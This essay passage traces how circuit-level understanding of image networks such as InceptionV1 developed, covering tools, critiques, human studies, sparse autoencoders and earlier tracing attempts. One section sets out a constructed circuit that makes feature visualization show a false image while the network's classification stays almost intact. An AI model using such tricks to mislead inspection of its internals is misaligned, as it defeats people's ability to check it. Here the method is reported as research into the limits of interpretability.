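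Computing power explains very little of the delay after 2012. It helped determine when AlexNet could be built, and more computing power let researchers try ideas faster and compare more networks. But AlexNet was trained on GTX 580 GPUs, whose price Epoch AI puts at around $300 each, and any group that could train the network could also afford to study its neurons.

### When trained networks became free to download

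The case for software is better, at least for the first two years. Krizhevsky and his colleagues published their training code in 2012, but according to a comparison in *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014), it came without trained networks. Anyone who wanted to look inside AlexNet had to obtain the ImageNet pictures, buy suitable graphics cards and train a copy, which took most of a week if everything worked the first time. Jia and colleagues warned that reproducing a published result could take a researcher or engineer months.

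Donahue and colleagues removed that obstacle in October 2013, when they announced the release of their copy's weights. The copy's first guess was wrong 42.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the original, so it was a close substitute. They said they wanted to encourage widespread analysis of what such networks compute, though most of their paper is about using the activations to recognise other kinds of images.

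Caffe replaced their software around the end of 2013. It processed an image in about 2.5 milliseconds on graphics cards and came with trained networks, including a version of AlexNet. In September 2014, BVLC (2014) put several of these networks into a common format. The collection later gained a copy of InceptionV1 and a page where users could post their own networks. BAIR, as the Berkeley group was later called, lists both on Caffe's website.

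For about a year, researchers who could not train a large network had nothing like AlexNet to study. After that, a lack of trained networks no longer kept anyone from looking at the weights.

### Gradients without algebra

Activation maximisation depends on gradients, and deriving them by hand is slow and error-prone. With automatic differentiation, a researcher writes only the forward calculation, and the program derives the gradient from it.

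Software for computing gradients was available before AlexNet. Yosinski and colleagues cite Theano (2010), a package with automatic differentiation, and Torch (2011), which supplied ready-made layers with their gradients. Caffe also supplied layers with gradients, which could be computed back to the input image. Anyone who invented a new kind of layer still had to write its gradient calculation.

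TensorFlow, Google's software package, made experiments of this kind easier. Mordvintsev had a version of DeepDream running in it by 2016, and *Feature Visualization* used it for all its experiments. Researchers using it could add something like the diversity term without deriving its gradient themselves. This probably made it quicker to improve the images, but TensorFlow wasn't necessary for making them, since researchers had been optimising images since 2009.

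### Tools for looking at neurons

Dedicated tools arrived later than trained networks. The table lists the main releases of all three kinds and the work each one saved researchers. For Theano and Torch, it gives the publication dates of the papers that describe them.

| Date | Release | What a researcher no longer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Theano | Derive gradients by hand |
| 2011 | Torch | Program standard layers and their gradients |
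| 2012 | AlexNet's training code | Write fast convolutions for a graphics card |
| October 2013 | DeCAF | Train a copy of AlexNet |
| About the end of 2013 | Caffe | Build a fast system for running trained networks |
| September 2014 | Common format for Caffe's trained networks | Work out how each network was stored |
| June 2015 | Deep Visualization Toolbox | Write a viewer, or make images for a close copy of AlexNet |
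| 1 July 2015 | DeepDream code | Program the optimisation with jitter |
| By 2016 | TensorFlow | Derive gradients for new objectives on a large network |
| November 2017 | Images for layers 3a to 5b of InceptionV1 | Make images for most of the network |
| March 2018 | Lucid | Tune the optimisation, or set up InceptionV1 |
| April 2020 | Microscope | Wait minutes to see a neuron |

Mordvintsev and colleagues built the DeepDream code on Caffe and kept its other dependencies to a minimum. Lucid went further by including InceptionV1, producing an image of a chosen neuron with one line of code, and running in a web browser on a free graphics card. By September 2018, Computer Vision News (2018) had printed sample Lucid code.

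Much of the saving came from already knowing the method, because the program itself was short. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* reimplemented the technique for a course project in about October 2021. Earlier researchers would have found those 50 lines harder to write, because they had neither the later frameworks nor the knowledge of which corrections worked.

Microscope also cut the wait to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds, according to OpenAI, which wrote that this had been essential for noticing unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. *Zoom In* had already described those detectors a month before Microscope's public release, so the team must have been using an earlier version. If each look at a neuron takes three minutes, 10,000 looks take 500 hours, compared with about 14 hours at five seconds each. Tracing a circuit involves returning to the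 same neurons repeatedly, so the shorter wait could decide whether a researcher bothers to check a hunch.

Microscope also gave every neuron its own web address, which made it easier to check other people's claims about that neuron. The addresses also helped readers tell which model a claim was about, since OpenAI mentioned five versions of InceptionV1 that could be confused.

### How much delay software can explain

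The shortage of trained networks plausibly delayed the field by about a year, and the shortage of convenient tools made naming neurons slower until at least 2015. Good tools help explain how a small team could examine thousands of neurons between 2018 and 2020. But software does not explain why nobody traced even a small circuit in the three years after the Deep Visualization Toolbox appeared, when trained networks and images of their neurons were free to download.

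The tools also existed partly because people were interested in the subject. Mordvintsev wrote the code that all the experiments in *Feature Visualization* relied on, and he, Olah and Schubert turned it into Lucid. If more people had wanted to study neurons in 2014, some of them would probably have written similar programs sooner. None of the released tools in the table was built mainly to display weights between hidden layers. When Olah began to investigate families of neurons in the early layers, he prototyped many of the weight diagrams himself, and Cammarata later extended them for *Curve Circuits*.

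## The view that the goal was not reached in 2020

The explanations so far all assume that researchers understood something in 2020 that nobody had understood before. Some people doubt this. If they are right, the figure of eight years is wrong, and the interval may not have ended.

The simplest argument for this position comes from Olah, who wrote in his slides a few months after *Zoom In* appeared that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". He challenged researchers to understand just one network completely and named InceptionV1 as the obvious choice. He thought success would change the whole debate about neural networks, even if it took immense effort. But he asked how anyone would define such an understanding formally, and left the question open.

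The remark doesn't contradict *Zoom In*, which claimed only to explain parts of a network. The team understood about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1 and a much smaller share of its circuits. Whether that counts as reaching the goal depends on what the goal was and how good the evidence was for those explanations.

### Selected examples and simple tasks

One complaint is that the team chose its examples. A network contains so many neurons and weights that a researcher who looks for long enough will find some that seem to fit together. Layers 3a and 3b of InceptionV1 have 256 and 480 neurons, which makes 122,880 pairs between them. If one pair in a thousand had weights that formed a suggestive pattern by chance, there would be about 120 such pairs to choose from. Statisticians demand stronger evidence when a researcher has tested many hypotheses, and *Zoom In* made no such correction. The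 images of single neurons raise the same worry. Those at the top of *Feature Visualization* are easy to describe, but most of a random selection from the deep layers of a later Inception network are strange and hard to make out.

The curve circuit is unlikely to be an accident, because the same arrangement of weights recurs, rotated, across curve detectors. The complaint is more serious for the dog-head and car circuits, because *Zoom In* describes only one of each.

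Another complaint is that detecting curves is too easy a task. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve by writing rules, and a dangerous failure in such a system is unlikely to come from a mechanism as simple as a curve detector. The team's best evidence also supports this complaint. The researchers built an artificial curve circuit by hand, which strongly suggests that they understood the original, but they could do so only because people already knew how to detect a curve.

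The work also depended on experts spending thousands of hours looking at neurons and guessing at mechanisms. That approach may never extend to networks thousands of times larger. And the results had little practical use. Removing the detector for right-facing heads caused the errors the team expected, but didn't fix a fault that anyone cared about. Finding a flaw that somebody else had deliberately hidden in a network would be a more convincing demonstration.

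One critic who made all four complaints in 2023 also conceded that the curve-detector work was thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt. This matters for the date because only the complaint about selection gives a reason to think an explanation might be false. The other three are about how much the team explained and what the explanations could be used for.

### Whether a short explanation is possible

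In their 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the goal itself was a mistake. They compare neural networks to the weather and the human mind. These are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts, many weak connections between them, and behaviour that depends on how the parts act together. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

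They also argue that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If such a short explanation were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system fails.

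InceptionV1 is a much easier target than the models Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind, since its weights take up only about 27 megabytes. The hand-built curve circuit could be short because the same pattern recurs at many orientations, which counts partly against their argument, but it worked less well on varied colours and textures, which is the kind of loss they predict.

They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control a model, for example to make it more honest. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison, as Olah does. The approach may well be the better way to make a model safe, but that would not show that the explanation of the curve detectors was wrong.

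### How much the images help people

Hendrycks and Hiscott list feature visualization among the disappointing methods. If they are right, much of the team's catalogue of neurons is in doubt, because the team used feature visualization to work out what most neurons detect.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well optimised images help people predict what activates neurons in InceptionV1. Each participant saw some images that activate a neuron strongly and some that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With optimised images, people were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But with ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

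The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 others gave the same result. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. The researchers also compared neurons that looked especially easy to interpret, most of them singled out in *Feature Visualization*, with neurons chosen at random. The difference was small and not statistically significant, which is some evidence against the complaint about selected examples, at least for single neurons.

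The design may have favoured photographs. Somebody who has seen nine clocks will pick the new photograph that shows a clock, even if the neuron is responding to the curved rim. Optimised images are supposed to separate the cause from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of a change:

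1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a neuron.
2. Make two copies and cover a square of 90x90 pixels in each, one where this reduces the activation most and the other where it reduces it least.
3. Show a participant nine example images for the neuron.
4. Ask which of the two copies activates the neuron more.

The 323 participants came from a crowdsourcing site, and two of the researchers also took the test. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter. Optimised images raised this to 68%, while photographs and other alternatives raised it to between 66% and 67%. The optimised images closed about a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score, and had no clear advantage over photographs.

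This is a disappointing result for feature visualization, but it is only weak evidence about the curve circuit. The researchers tested neurons from two kinds of branch in InceptionV1, neither of which contains the curve detectors. Participants also had only nine images to work from, while the Circuits team could draw its own curves, rotate photographs and read the weights.

### Whether newer networks are easier to understand

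InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether better networks have clearer neurons. A larger network has more room to give each feature its own neuron, and a more accurate one might process pictures more as people do. The study covered nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, using the task in which people choose between two photographs.

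People scored around 80% for every network when the examples were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the two most recent designs did worse. The comparison is less fair with optimised images, because researchers had developed the technique for making them mainly on InceptionV1.

The results were more worrying on a harder version of the task, which was tested on two of the networks. The normal version uses the photographs in the collection that activate a neuron most and least. The harder version uses photographs that activate it strongly or weakly but less extremely, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with optimised images it dropped almost to chance. People had learned what each neuron responds to most strongly, but they couldn't reliably predict its response to less extreme images.

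This is a good reason to distrust labels based on a few striking images, and many labels in the Circuits catalogue were assigned after only a few minutes of attention. The objection is weaker for the curve detectors, because Cammarata hand-sorted images that activated them weakly as well as images that activated them strongly.

Wieland Brendel worked on all three of these studies, so it helps that another group has checked the method. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 54% for a vision transformer. Participants could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could work out the answer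 by elimination.

Scores from the earlier studies therefore overstate how well people understood the neurons, by different amounts for different networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer does better relative to these new baselines.

Colin and colleagues then designed tests without this flaw. They asked people to click on the part of a new picture where a feature would respond, or to describe the feature in words. They analysed answers from 377 participants, who judged features from six vision transformers. For the larger of two networks trained on labelled photographs, participants scored 86 for clicking in the right place, where chance is 50. They scored between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks of the same size. People were most confident about their descriptions for DINOv2, the network with the lowest score, so confidence can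 be a poor guide to understanding.

These results suggest that InceptionV1 was a favourable network to study. *ESSI* (2026), which describes a way to search for features in a vision model, goes further, calling InceptionV1's readable early layers a piece of luck and "the exception, not the norm". If so, the 2020 discovery was real, but it was about an unusually readable part of one network.

### Images that an engineer can fake

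All these tests used ordinary networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which feature visualization produces wrong results. Their trick works because a program can easily tell an optimised image from a photograph.

Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. In simplified form, they then build a new neuron:

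A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number, such as 100. If a photograph gives D = 3 and F = 5, then E is 1 and A is ReLU(3 − 100) + ReLU(5 − 0) = 5, the same as F. If an optimised image produces the same values, E is 0 and A is ReLU(3 − 0) + ReLU(5 − 100) = 3, the same as D. On photographs, neuron A is a feather detector. But anyone who tries to visualize it gets a doughnut.

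The researchers added such circuits to InceptionV1 for every neuron in the last layer. The images changed completely, but the network's accuracy in classifying photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 neurons in one layer produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

The Circuits team studied a network that nobody had tampered with, so this shows only that the method can fail. Geirhos and his co-authors also looked for a similar problem in the unmodified InceptionV1. They made an optimised image for each category, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised cat was about as similar to photographed cats as a photograph from an unrelated category was. The similarity rose only in the last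 third.

They concluded that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs. That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test covered only images optimised for the output neurons. It included none for curve detectors, whose optimised images pass through just a few layers.

They also proved a general limit on feature visualization, which finds the image that activates a neuron most, and sometimes the one that activates it least. Two very different functions can agree at both points. Between x = 0 and x = 1, for example, x² and √x are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1. But at x = 0.5, x² is 0.25, which is closer to the minimum, while √x is about 0.71, which is closer to the maximum. Someone who knows only the two extremes can't tell which function they have. The proof covers neural networks in general, as well as several simpler kinds of function.

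Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and they advise researchers to combine the images with other methods, as Olah and his co-authors had. The case for the curve detectors holds up well by that standard, since only one of its seven arguments relies on optimised images. Many other neurons in the catalogue were never studied as thoroughly, so the figure of 3,000 understood neurons is less secure than the explanation of the ten curve detectors.

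### What sparse autoencoders added

Even perfect images would not have separated the features that share a polysemantic neuron. Researchers later partly solved this problem with sparse autoencoders, which they developed mainly for language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present, and b is a constant. There are more features than neurons. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ(x), which pushes most fᵢ(x) to zero.

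The earlier example of spaniels, terriers and cars shows why the penalty helps. A car activates both neurons, which gives the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could represent this as one unit of "spaniel", in the direction (1, 0), plus one unit of "terrier", in the direction (0, 1), for a total strength of 2. It could also use a single "car" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of 1.41. Both representations are accurate, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it.

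Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in 2024. It filled gaps among the curve detectors and separated features in neurons that had puzzled the Circuits team. The autoencoder split one second-layer neuron, which had fitted none of the team's categories, into detectors of brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complicated edge patterns. A boundary detector in layer 3b turned out to combine a general boundary feature with one for the edges of fur.

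The clearest case was a neuron in layer 3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Most of its activity came from two ordinary curve features and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty. The third feature became weaker and the two ordinary ones became stronger, as one would expect if the network stored two separate curves.

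Gorton described this as a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count. Gorton repeated the team's tests with drawn curves and found both features that closely matched the known curve detectors and the ones missing from the 2020 catalogue. This is stronger evidence that the catalogue was incomplete than that it was wrong.

The later layers, where polysemantic neurons are most common, have had less attention. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied layers 4a to 4e with a sparse autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation. InceptionV1 divides each of these layers into parallel branches with grids of different sizes, and Bozoukov found that the branches specialise. In layers 4b and 4c, the branch with 5x5 grids contributes most to features for animals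 in particular poses or positions, while in 4d and 4e it contributes to features for particular kinds of dog.

Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in layer 4b both feed a feature for animal faces in 4c. This looks much like the dog-head circuit that Olah and his co-authors had described, and it is encouraging that Bozoukov found it with a different method. But Bozoukov gives only examples, so most of the later layers remain unexplained.

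The idea of a separate detector for each orientation may need revising. In 2026, researchers including Cammarata, who had led the original study, concluded that the curve neurons all read from one continuous range. Fel and colleagues replaced single directions with small groups of directions, because many features seem to have an internal structure that one direction can't describe. In artificial data where they knew the right answer, their method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

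A simplified example shows how separate neurons can read from a continuous range. A layer could store the orientation θ of a curve as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron with weights (cos 30°, sin 30°) then computes cos(θ − 30°). It outputs 1 for a curve at 30°, 0.5 for one at 90°, and 0 after the ReLU for one at 150°. Other neurons can read the same two numbers with different weights and prefer other orientations. (The real detectors respond to a narrower range of angles, which takes more than two numbers.)

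On this account, the ten neurons are samples from something continuous, and the gaps between them matter less than they seemed to in 2020. The weights still work as the team described, so the new account is a better description of the same mechanism. But researchers were still revising their account of the best-understood neurons six years later.

Other recent work on convolutional networks describes them more coarsely. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) splits the output of two ResNets exactly into contributions from individual blocks of layers and from combinations of blocks, and finds that different images rely on different combinations. The method covers the whole network but doesn't identify what any neuron detects. Because the number of combinations doubles with each added block, deeper networks will need approximations.

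### A similar detector in mice

Neuroscientists have offered an unexpected reply to the complaint about selected examples. Ding, Tran and colleagues found cells in mice that resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They posted a first version in 2023 as *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*.

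The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's responses. For each cell, they used these networks to generate 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the cell's strongest predicted response. This method is close to feature visualization with a diversity term. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 cells in eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the best single image, a little below the prediction.

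For many cells, the images had two parts. One part always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of cells, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Such a cell would be useful for finding the boundary of an object, and in tests on the predictive network, the images that activated the cells most tended to contain boundaries.

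Ding and colleagues write that this finding in mice closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is more impressive because nobody on the Circuits team had expected to find such neurons. Researchers might have gone looking for curve detectors in a network, since biologists already knew of them in animals. Because a similar detector also turns up in mice, the team is unlikely to have imagined the high-low frequency detectors while searching through thousands of neurons.

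The match is only partial. The mouse cells respond most to a particular pattern on one side, whereas the neurons in InceptionV1 respond to smooth areas in general. The researchers made the comparison in their discussion and did not test the two systems side by side. They compared what the cells respond to, not how earlier cells produce the response. In a separate dataset, they examined connections and found that cells tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the cells that feed them, but they did not look for the two groups of inputs that the Circuits team had found in the weights. The study therefore supports the claim that the feature is real but does not test the circuit.

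### When the goal was reached, by different definitions

The critics and the Circuits team agree more than their tone suggests. Much of their disagreement about the date comes from defining success differently.

| Definition of success | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one small circuit well enough to build a working imitation | 2020, with full details in January 2021 | The artificial curve detectors |
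| Predicting the effect of an edit on the network's answers | 2020, in at least one case | The removal of the right-facing head detector |
| Having someone outside the team repeat the tests on the curve detectors | 2024 | Gorton's tests with drawn curves |
| Separating features that share neurons | From 2024, in part | Gorton's and Bozoukov's examples |
| Explaining a whole network used for photographs | Not yet | Most circuits in InceptionV1 remain untraced |
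| Understanding newer vision networks better than InceptionV1 | Not yet | The tests by Zimmermann, Colin and their colleagues |
| Using such circuits to solve a practical problem | No clear example | The critics' complaint still stands |

The definition of circuit-level understanding used here matches the first two rows. A claim about a small part of a network can meet that definition even if nobody understands the rest. So 2020 is a defensible date for when someone first understood part of a large convolutional network, and the interval of about eight years is valid.

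A stricter definition of the goal would also change the explanation of the pace. If the goal is to understand a whole network, it remains unmet more than six years after *Zoom In*. Doubt about whether to look at weights and a lack of trained networks cannot explain that delay. The more likely obstacles are that features share neurons and that each circuit takes so much expert work. The view that methods set the pace is therefore stronger for the years since 2020 than for the years before.

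## Whether it could have been done sooner

The competing explanations can be tested against one another because they predict different things about the years before and after *Zoom In*. Several groups tried to follow connections inside networks before 2020. Since then, others have written programs that do part of what the Circuits team did by hand.

### What each explanation predicts

| If this set the pace | One would expect |
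|---|---|
| Methods | Somebody traces a circuit soon after the last necessary tool appears, and probably more than one group does |
| Doubt about single neurons | Others follow quickly once a clear example is in print, even without new tools |
| A different research goal | People who study connections stop once they know which ones matter for an answer |
| People and career rewards | Usable tools lie idle for years |
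| Hours of labour | Automation makes later circuits much quicker to explain |
| Computing power and software | Early attempts stay small because the machines are too slow |

The answer depends largely on which necessary tool arrived last. If it was the set of images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah's first attempts came at most about a year later, as the methods view predicts. If photographs, gradients and a downloadable copy of AlexNet were enough, his first attempts came more than four years after the tools were available. That delay would not prove that careers were to blame, because doubt or a different goal would have had the same effect.

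### A symmetry detector in 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the oldest attempt when they examined a symmetry detector in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). According to Bau, they were looking for a plausible model of the brain and wanted to know whether training alone could produce a reasonable algorithm. Most engineers in 2012 did not have this reason to read the weights.

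An invented network shows why such weights are easy to read. Suppose a row has four pixels, each 0 or 1, and a hidden neuron computes

h = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ − x₄

The symmetric row 1, 0, 0, 1 gives a sum of 0, while 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 1 and 0, 0, 1, 0 gives −2. The outer pair of pixels can contribute only −1, 0 or 1, and the inner pair only −2, 0 or 2, so a mismatch in one pair cannot cancel a mismatch in the other. A second neuron with weights of the opposite sign detects the negative sums. The row is symmetric exactly when both neurons output zero after the ReLU.

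Anyone who sees these eight weights can work out the algorithm, because each weight applies to a pixel. The 1986 researchers had the right goal and expected to find something sensible, but they did not have to name any neurons first. Their success is therefore weak evidence of whether reading weights would have worked on the hidden layers of a large network.

### Graphs of connections, 2016 and 2017

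In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) treated a network as a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. They built a program called CNNVis to display it and help experts diagnose and improve networks. The number of arrows made the graph hard to display. *A Visual Analysis System for Analyzing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a workshop paper on the same program, explains that CNNVis groups similar layers and shows one from each group, groups the neurons in that layer, and then bundles the connections between the same groups of neurons.

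The bundles make the picture readable, but they hide details needed to trace a circuit. A thick line between two groups of neurons does not show, for example, that a wheel detector excites a car detector from the lower part of its grid. Still, CNNVis shows that by 2016 at least one group of researchers thought connections between hidden neurons were worth displaying.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, went further in one respect. They did not assume that a neuron detects only one thing, and gave the example of one that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. Their program splits each neuron in four layers of VGG-16 into 20 or 40 "part patterns", depending on the layer. It starts at the top layer and works down, linking each pattern to 15 patterns in the layer above. It favours links in which the two patterns keep a steady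 distance from each other across many images. In simplified notation, the expected position p of a lower pattern, given the position p′ of an upper one, follows a bell curve:

P(p | p′) = N(p; p′ + d, σ²)

where d is the usual offset between them and σ is the typical deviation from it. If a horse's ear usually lies 20 pixels above the middle of its face, and the program finds the face at a height of 100 pixels, it looks for the ear around 120.

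The patterns were more consistent in position than the neurons they came from. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the distance between a pattern and landmarks such as a bird's head varied from image to image. As a fraction of the image's diagonal, the variation averaged 0.064 for the patterns and 0.140 for the original neurons. Using the graph and three labelled examples of a head, they also found heads in new pictures more accurately, on average, than with the ten other methods they tried, which gave them the kind of score that reviewers liked.

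But the links are not circuits, because the formula uses none of the weights between neurons. Ears and faces occur together in photographs of horses, so the graph could link an ear neuron to a face neuron even if the weight between them were zero. Zhang and colleagues had a network, an interest in structure, and a better account of neurons with several meanings than most people had in 2017, but they described which parts appear together, not how the network computes one from another.

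### Routes through the network, 2018

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the neurons that a network needs in order to classify a particular image. They multiplied each neuron's output by an adjustable number λ, called a gate, and searched for gates that minimise

L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + 0.05 × Σ λ

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the original network gives for image x, f(x; λ) is the set from the network with gates, and L measures how much the two sets differ. No gate may be negative, and the second term pushes as many as possible to zero. The search takes 30 steps for each image.

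Wang and colleagues' method selected an average of 13.5% of the neurons in VGG-16, which were enough to keep the network's top prediction the same. When they instead removed the neurons with the smallest weights or the weakest activations, they had to keep almost 89% to preserve the prediction. Switching off the most important 1% of the selected neurons, or 0.13% of all neurons, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points. They also applied the method to AlexNet in a supplement.

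This is good evidence about which neurons matter, but not about how they affect one another. For a photograph of a car, the gates of a wheel neuron and a car neuron might both be open whether the wheel neuron excited the car neuron or the two contributed to the answer by separate routes. The team used the gates mainly to recognise images altered to fool the network, and they did not need to distinguish between these two cases to do that.

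Two other projects from late 2018 had similar aims. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) finds the path that matters for each category and uses it to build a smaller network that needs less computation. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a program that extracts such paths and displays them at several levels, from whole layers down to the activations of single neurons. Experts can use it to see where the paths of an altered image and a normal one diverge.

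### Summit, 2019

The closest attempt outside Olah's group was *SUMMIT* (April 2019), in which Hohman, Park and colleagues at Georgia Tech mapped connections in InceptionV1. Unlike Zhang's team, they used the trained weights. To measure one neuron's influence on another, they applied the grid of weights between them to the first neuron's activation map and recorded the largest value in the result. For each image, they noted the five strongest influences on every neuron, then counted how often each connection was among those five across all images of a category. They used PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, to select the most important neurons and connections for a diagram.

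In the diagram for tench, a kind of fish, the early layers contained detectors for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs of tench and found that most show a person holding the fish.

A tench diagram resembles a circuit, with an image for each neuron and lines between them, but it omits information because the program records only the largest value the grid produces. If the values are 5, 2 and −8, the program records 5, and a reader cannot see where in the grid the influence comes from. If they are 0, −3 and −6, it records 0, and a strongly inhibiting connection looks like no connection. A diagram of this kind would miss half the mechanism of the curve and dog-head circuits. Hohman and colleagues also did not report changing any weights to test whether the diagrams were right.

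None of this was due to slow machines. One graphics card produced the diagram for one category in a few minutes, and a workstation with eight cards produced all 1,000 in less than a day. Hohman and colleagues wanted to summarise how a network represents a whole category, and their measure of influence was adequate for that.

### What the early attempts suggest

These attempts best fit the view that researchers had a different goal. Liu, Zhang, Wang and Hohman all studied relations between hidden neurons, and each stopped when they could diagnose a network, locate a part, detect an altered image or summarise a category. Others besides Olah therefore looked at the connections between layers, but they ranked or grouped them instead of interpreting them.

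The dates give the methods view some support. A second group, Hohman and colleagues, was mapping the same network less than a year and a half after *Feature Visualization* appeared, using images they made with Lucid and example photographs from that article's appendix. Olah and Satyanarayan had complained in March 2018 that researchers studied interpretability techniques in isolation, and both groups then combined them.

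However, the measure of influence did not depend on those images. It needs only activations and weights, which anyone with a copy of AlexNet had from October 2013. The Wang team's gates did not depend on images of neurons either. Besides Olah's own work, four projects on paths through networks appeared between 2018 and April 2019. Better images can explain only some of them, and the growth of the field is an equally good explanation for the others.

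Computing power is a weak explanation for the delay in this comparison. Hohman and colleagues did criticise CNNVis because it did not scale to large datasets with many categories, but that would have been a problem for someone summarising ImageNet, not for someone tracing one circuit.

### Pruning a network down to one neuron's circuit

After 2020, researchers began to automate the choice of which connections to look at. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) adapted pruning, in which engineers delete unimportant weights to make a network smaller. They deleted grids of weights instead of single weights, and tried to preserve the behaviour of one chosen neuron rather than the accuracy of the whole network.

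Their program gives each grid a score:

score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

where a is the value that the grid contributes at one position and ∂f/∂a is how strongly the chosen neuron's response f depends on that value. A grid that contributes 2 and 0 at two positions, where the gradients are 3 and 5, scores (6 + 0) / 2 = 3. One that contributes 1 and 1, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5, scores 0.5, so the program would delete it first. It does not retrain what remains, because retraining could create a mechanism that was not in the original.

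The team tested this on AlexNet, a version of Inception and two other networks, using 2,000 photographs to check whether the chosen neuron still responded to the same things. Scores based on gradients did better than the size of the weights in every network. In the most striking case, a neuron in AlexNet's third layer depended on 12,864 grids, but 13 were enough to reproduce its activations closely. All 13 fit into one diagram that runs back to the pixels. The optimised image for this neuron suggested something complicated, but according to the diagram the neuron mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. Here the weights corrected a misleading picture, which is the reverse of the order the methods view assumes.

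Hamblin and colleagues also studied a neuron that responds to both terriers' faces and ridged metal cylinders, pruning the network once for each kind of picture. The two resulting circuits shared most of their first-layer grids but diverged in later layers. This suggests that the neuron has two separate meanings, rather than a single one that people have overlooked.

The program saves a researcher from searching through thousands of grids, but a person still has to look at the 13 it keeps and say what they compute. Many neurons need far more than 13, and some quickly lose their original behaviour under heavy pruning.

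### Finding the car circuit again

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) started from a concept instead of a neuron. A researcher supplies pictures, and the program finds neurons in successive layers that respond to them and influence one another. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies the activation of the first by the gradient of the second's response. It picks a fixed number of neurons in each layer, then goes back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons until the selection stops changing.

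Given 100 photographs of cars, the program found all four neurons in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had described in *Zoom In*, along with more car detectors. Choosing the photographs was the main job left to a person.

The team also tested whether such circuits affect the network's output. They trained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two things, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. When they cut the circuit for sports cars and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every category that included a loafer, apparently because it could still recognise the loafer but not the car. Cutting random neurons, or neurons chosen by the size of their weights, had almost no effect.

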